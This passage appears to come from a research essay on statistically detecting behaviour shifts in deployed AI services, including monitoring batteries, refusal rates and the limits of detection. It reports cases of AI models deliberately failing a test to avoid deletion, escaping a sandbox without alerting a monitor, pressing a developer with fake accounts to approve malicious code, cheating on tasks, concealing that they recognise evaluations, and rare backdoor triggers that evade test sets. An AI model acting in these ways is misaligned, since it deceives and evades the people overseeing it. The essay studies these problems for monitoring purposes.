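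The number of test tasks also affects how small a change can be detected. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks every day. In one day's results, a change is significant at the 5% level only if it reaches 13.8 percentage points. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400. On that basis, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 900 tasks, or 18 days, which is longer than the four days the length limit lasted. The lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, long enough for the tracker to detect a 3-point drop but not a 1-point drop.

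#### Lasting changes and unclear notices

Most lasting changes are routine model replacements, such as OpenAI's updates to the alias chat-latest. A series of daily measurements can reveal a replacement if the new model behaves differently enough from the old one.

Other notices give too little detail to classify the shift. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced a potential problem on 27 October, but its first message didn't specify whether "performance" meant the quality of answers or their speed. An operator whose alarm sounded that morning could have matched it to the notice by date, but couldn't have learned from that message what had changed.

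### Regime tests on AI data

None of these studies fits a Markov-switching model to a deployed system or applies an identification-robust test. The log-probability tracker compares neighbouring windows, and its developers mention the cumulative sum only as a possible improvement. Chauvin and colleagues use a fixed cut-off, and Kirgis and colleagues compare two dates. Xie recommends change-point detection but reports no data. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues come closest with their work on right and wrong answers, but they used no test that controls false alarms. Someone may have applied the Monte Carlo tests to AI metrics elsewhere, but the evidence for these tests so far comes from simulations and economic data.

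The confirmed incidents also suggest that regime tests aren't always the right tool. In each temporary state, the system left its normal behaviour once and returned once, but a convincing case for recurrence takes about ten visits to the abnormal regime. An alarm rule would have been more useful to the operator at the time, and a search for two break dates would have described the episode well afterwards.

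The hourly log-probability data would suit a regime test. The monitor followed each service for 83 days on average, which gives about 2,000 hourly observations per service. Two services, a Hermes model at Nebius and a DeepSeek model at Fireworks, each had three suspected changes. The researchers dated these changes but didn't test whether the log-probabilities ever returned to an earlier level. A return would suggest the provider was alternating between versions of a model.

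## What a detected regime shows about capability or disposition

A regime is a property of a series of numbers, and the series alone can't establish that the AI system that produced it has two dispositions or that the system's capability changed.

### From a regime to its cause

An analyst can attribute a regime to the model only if the shift comes from the model itself, rather than from the judge, the collecting software, or another part of the service such as a safety filter, a hidden instruction or a search tool. The score must also measure the trait in question, and the change must also appear on prompts outside the battery.

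A disposition in Kaplan's sense is stable, but it can still produce two regimes. Suppose a provider tells a chatbot to be cautious at some times and not at others, and the refusal rate alternates between 10% and 5%. The service has two regimes, but the model may have had one disposition throughout, which is to refuse more when told to be cautious. If the provider instead alternates between two models, there are two dispositions. Users would see the same refusals in both cases, but the provider would fix the first by changing an instruction and the second by changing a model.

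Claims about capability face a different problem, because a system may be able to do more than its score shows. Success is good evidence of ability, but failure is much weaker evidence of inability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion.

Refusals complicate claims about both capability and disposition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts them, without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's test rounds. Counting them as failures would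 give a success rate of about 16%. If the refusal rate halved, the success rate would rise to about 31% with no change in the model's skill.

Refusals can also hide a disposition. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but two of them often refused to take part in the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so its refusals are little evidence of what it would do if it accepted.

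### Controls that separate the causes

The simplest control is to record several metrics for the same prompts. In this hypothetical example, a system's score on a set of tasks falls from 80% to 72% for four different reasons.

| Constructed example | Score | Tasks refused | Tool failures | Score on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| The model refuses more | 72% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
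| A search tool fails | 72% | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| The provider allows less reasoning | 72% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| The provider substitutes a weaker model | 72% | 0% | 0% | 72% |

The extra columns identify refusals and tool failures. The last column is reliable only if the tasks lost to these were typical, since a model that starts refusing hard tasks will seem to improve because the remaining tasks are easier. If the same set of tasks is used throughout, the analyst can avoid this problem by comparing only the tasks that the system attempted in both regimes.

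A frozen reference model can help identify changes caused by tools. If it uses the same search tool as the monitored system and both scores fall together, the tool is the likely cause. If only the monitored system's score falls, the cause is probably on the provider's side. The reference score doesn't show which change the provider made, because the reference runs on the operator's own hardware and its score stays the same whether the provider has replaced the model, added a filter or cut the computing power.

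To separate the last two rows of the table, the operator has to change the suspected cause deliberately. If the service lets users set the amount of reasoning, the operator can send the battery at a low and a high setting, in random order within the same hour, so that both settings face the same version of the service. If less reasoning explains the drop, the low setting should reproduce it and a fixed high setting should prevent it. With 200 fresh prompts a day at each setting for four days, a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 10% would be 3.8 standard errors.

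An intervention can also show that a plausible explanation is incomplete. Kaplan found that reasoning hid the effects of harmful training, which suggests that the model reasoned its way back to good answers. But replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide these effects, about half as much as real reasoning did, though Kaplan considers this estimate less certain. Reasoning therefore seems to hide the effects partly because the model has a reasoning phase, not only because of what it reasons.

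Such an experiment shows that a cause can produce the shift. To show that it produced the shift in June, the operator also needs evidence that the setting changed then, such as a provider's notice or a drop in the number of reasoning tokens on the bill. Outside testers can't change a provider's hardware or routing, so they depend on what the provider discloses about those causes.

### A study of three states within a conversation

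Regimes may also occur within a single conversation. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes three. In "normal performance" the model does what the user asks. In "functional refusal" it declares itself unable to do something that it can do elsewhere, and in "meta-narrative" it talks about its own role and limits. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.)

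The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model. Lee gave every turn one of the three labels. Normal performance was the main label until about turn 30, after which the other two became more common. The model readily analysed other companies but often declined to judge its own provider, and it wrote that this looked inconsistent from outside.

Lee assumed that the states were discrete and didn't test this. The labels are mutually exclusive by definition, so they would have produced separate states from any conversation. Lee fitted a statistical model, but its central quantity is a continuous "gap" between the pressure on the AI system to be cautious and the system's competence, with a penalty on large changes from one turn to the next. That is closer to drift than to switching. Lee chose the strength of the penalty so that the meta-narrative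 state would have an average probability of about one half in turns with that label. Lee then interprets these middling probabilities as a sign that the state arises near a transition, although they result from the choice of penalty. Lee acknowledges that this choice was a matter of interpretation.

The design also can't distinguish a change of state from a change of topic. Lee selected sessions in which the model had refused questions about its provider, and such questions became more frequent as the conversation went on. A model following one fixed rule, to avoid judging its provider, could produce much the same sequence. A better test would put the same question at turn 5 in some conversations and turn 60 in others, with the earlier topics in random order. If earlier refusals made the model more likely to refuse an identical question, that would be evidence of a persistent state. Lee presents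 the study as a demonstration of method and leaves replication to later work.

### Real states or useful summaries

Even a valid test leaves open whether regimes exist in the system or only in the analyst's description of it. Economists have faced this question about recessions, and neuroscientists about animals' choices.

The best argument that economic regimes are real is that they match evidence outside the model. Hamilton's two-regime model closely matched the official dates of recessions, and recessions also show up in data the model never used, such as unemployment. The match with official dates is weaker support than it seems, however, because the committee that sets them looks at output, which the model also used. The sceptics' best argument is that the regimes depend on the analyst's choices. Boldin's better-fitting solutions divided the same years differently, and longer series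 produced more regimes. Diebold and Inoue's doubt about calling either of two equally good descriptions true also applies here.

The animal experiments give stronger evidence that the states are real. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a pattern. They fitted hidden Markov models in which each state has its own rule for turning the stimulus, the previous choice and other inputs into a decision. In the three-state model, mice were either "engaged", relying mostly on the stimulus, or biased to the left or right. The typical mouse stayed engaged for 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13. One mouse was right 90% of the time when engaged and about 60% when biased.

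Ashwood and colleagues then tested whether gradual drift could explain the choices instead of discrete states. For every mouse, the three-state model predicted unseen choices better than a model whose decision rule changed gradually. The two models did about equally well on choices simulated from a drifting process, so drift of that kind wouldn't explain the three-state model's clear advantage on the real data. Response times, which the model hadn't used, differed between engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* also cites evidence that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states.

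Even so, there may not be three states. Predictions kept improving slightly with four and five states, and Ashwood and colleagues kept three because that model was simpler and easier to interpret. The fourth state mostly split "engaged" into two versions with slightly different biases. Mice in a second task seemed to have four states, and most people in a third task had two. Differences in response time between states don't settle the question, because dividing a continuous level of attention into high and low would produce them too. The states may also describe only the mouse's output, since an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *One Brain, Multiple and Simultaneous Alternative Decision Strategies* found that the mouse brain can compute several strategies at once. Many researchers don't need to resolve this. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision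 axis*, for example, uses the same kind of model only to pick out periods of good performance.

The evidence for discrete switching in these mice is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of states. Whether switching is discrete is often easier to determine for AI systems, because a deployment log can show that two versions of a model were running. Without a log, an outside auditor can adapt the response-time check by fitting regimes to the refusals alone, then checking whether reply length, speed or log-probabilities jump on the same dates. Simultaneous jumps would suggest a real change in the service. If nothing else changes, the regimes may still usefully summarise the refusals, but the auditor has little reason to look for a separate mechanism behind each one.

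### Behaviour too rare to move the rate

Finding only one regime in a series doesn't show that the system has no harmful behaviour. Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of requests, and a change makes it also refuse whenever a certain phrase appears, which happens in one request in a thousand. The overall refusal rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even if the operator knew the date of the change, they would need about 745,000 fresh prompts before it and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 200 prompts a day, each set would take about ten years to collect.

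A fixed set of test prompts may never reveal the change. If the operator draws 200 prompts at random, there is an 82% chance that none contains the phrase, and rerunning the same prompts doesn't help.

A rarely triggered behaviour is easier to find if it never happens without the trigger, as with a chatbot that reveals passwords. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, about 3,000 fresh prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one. But a judge that wrongly flags one reply in a thousand would produce as many false cases as real ones, so people would have to check every flagged reply. If the operator suspects a particular trigger, building a separate set of tests around it is much more efficient. Hidden behaviours may also affect a model's other answers. Kaplan cites Zanbaghi and colleagues, who detected deliberately planted behaviours from changes in a model's answers to a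 fixed set of test questions.

A tiny effect on the average can still matter. If a service handles ten million requests a day, a trigger that appears in one request per thousand affects 10,000 requests a day.

### Models that recognise tests

A battery can also miss a change because the model identifies its prompts as tests. Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate in ordinary use rises from 5% to 10%, but it still refuses only 5% of the prompts it identifies as tests. If it identifies 90% of the battery's prompts as tests, the measured rate rises by only half a point. With 200 fresh prompts a day, that is about a third of the measured rate's daily standard deviation. If it identifies all of them as tests, the change does not affect the measured rate.

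Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, though cheema finds the company's wording confusing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's account of that work, models sometimes behaved differently when monitored. A model's replies may not reveal that it has recognised a test. In earlier AISI tests that IAPS describes, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

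However, recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the change isn't always an improvement. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. How a model interprets a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

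Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. But if the effect is real, an operator who added such a line halfway through a series could cause a large shift without any change in the model.

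A model's ability to recognise tests also makes an apparent improvement hard to interpret. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. A regime test on the scores would detect the improvement under either explanation.

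Kaplan checked for this problem and found that the prompts that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but couldn't rule the problem out. A more direct check is to compare the battery with similar decisions in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. An operator with access to real traffic can track the difference between the two as a separate series. If the battery results stay flat while that difference shifts, either the system has changed in a way the battery doesn't detect, or its users have changed.
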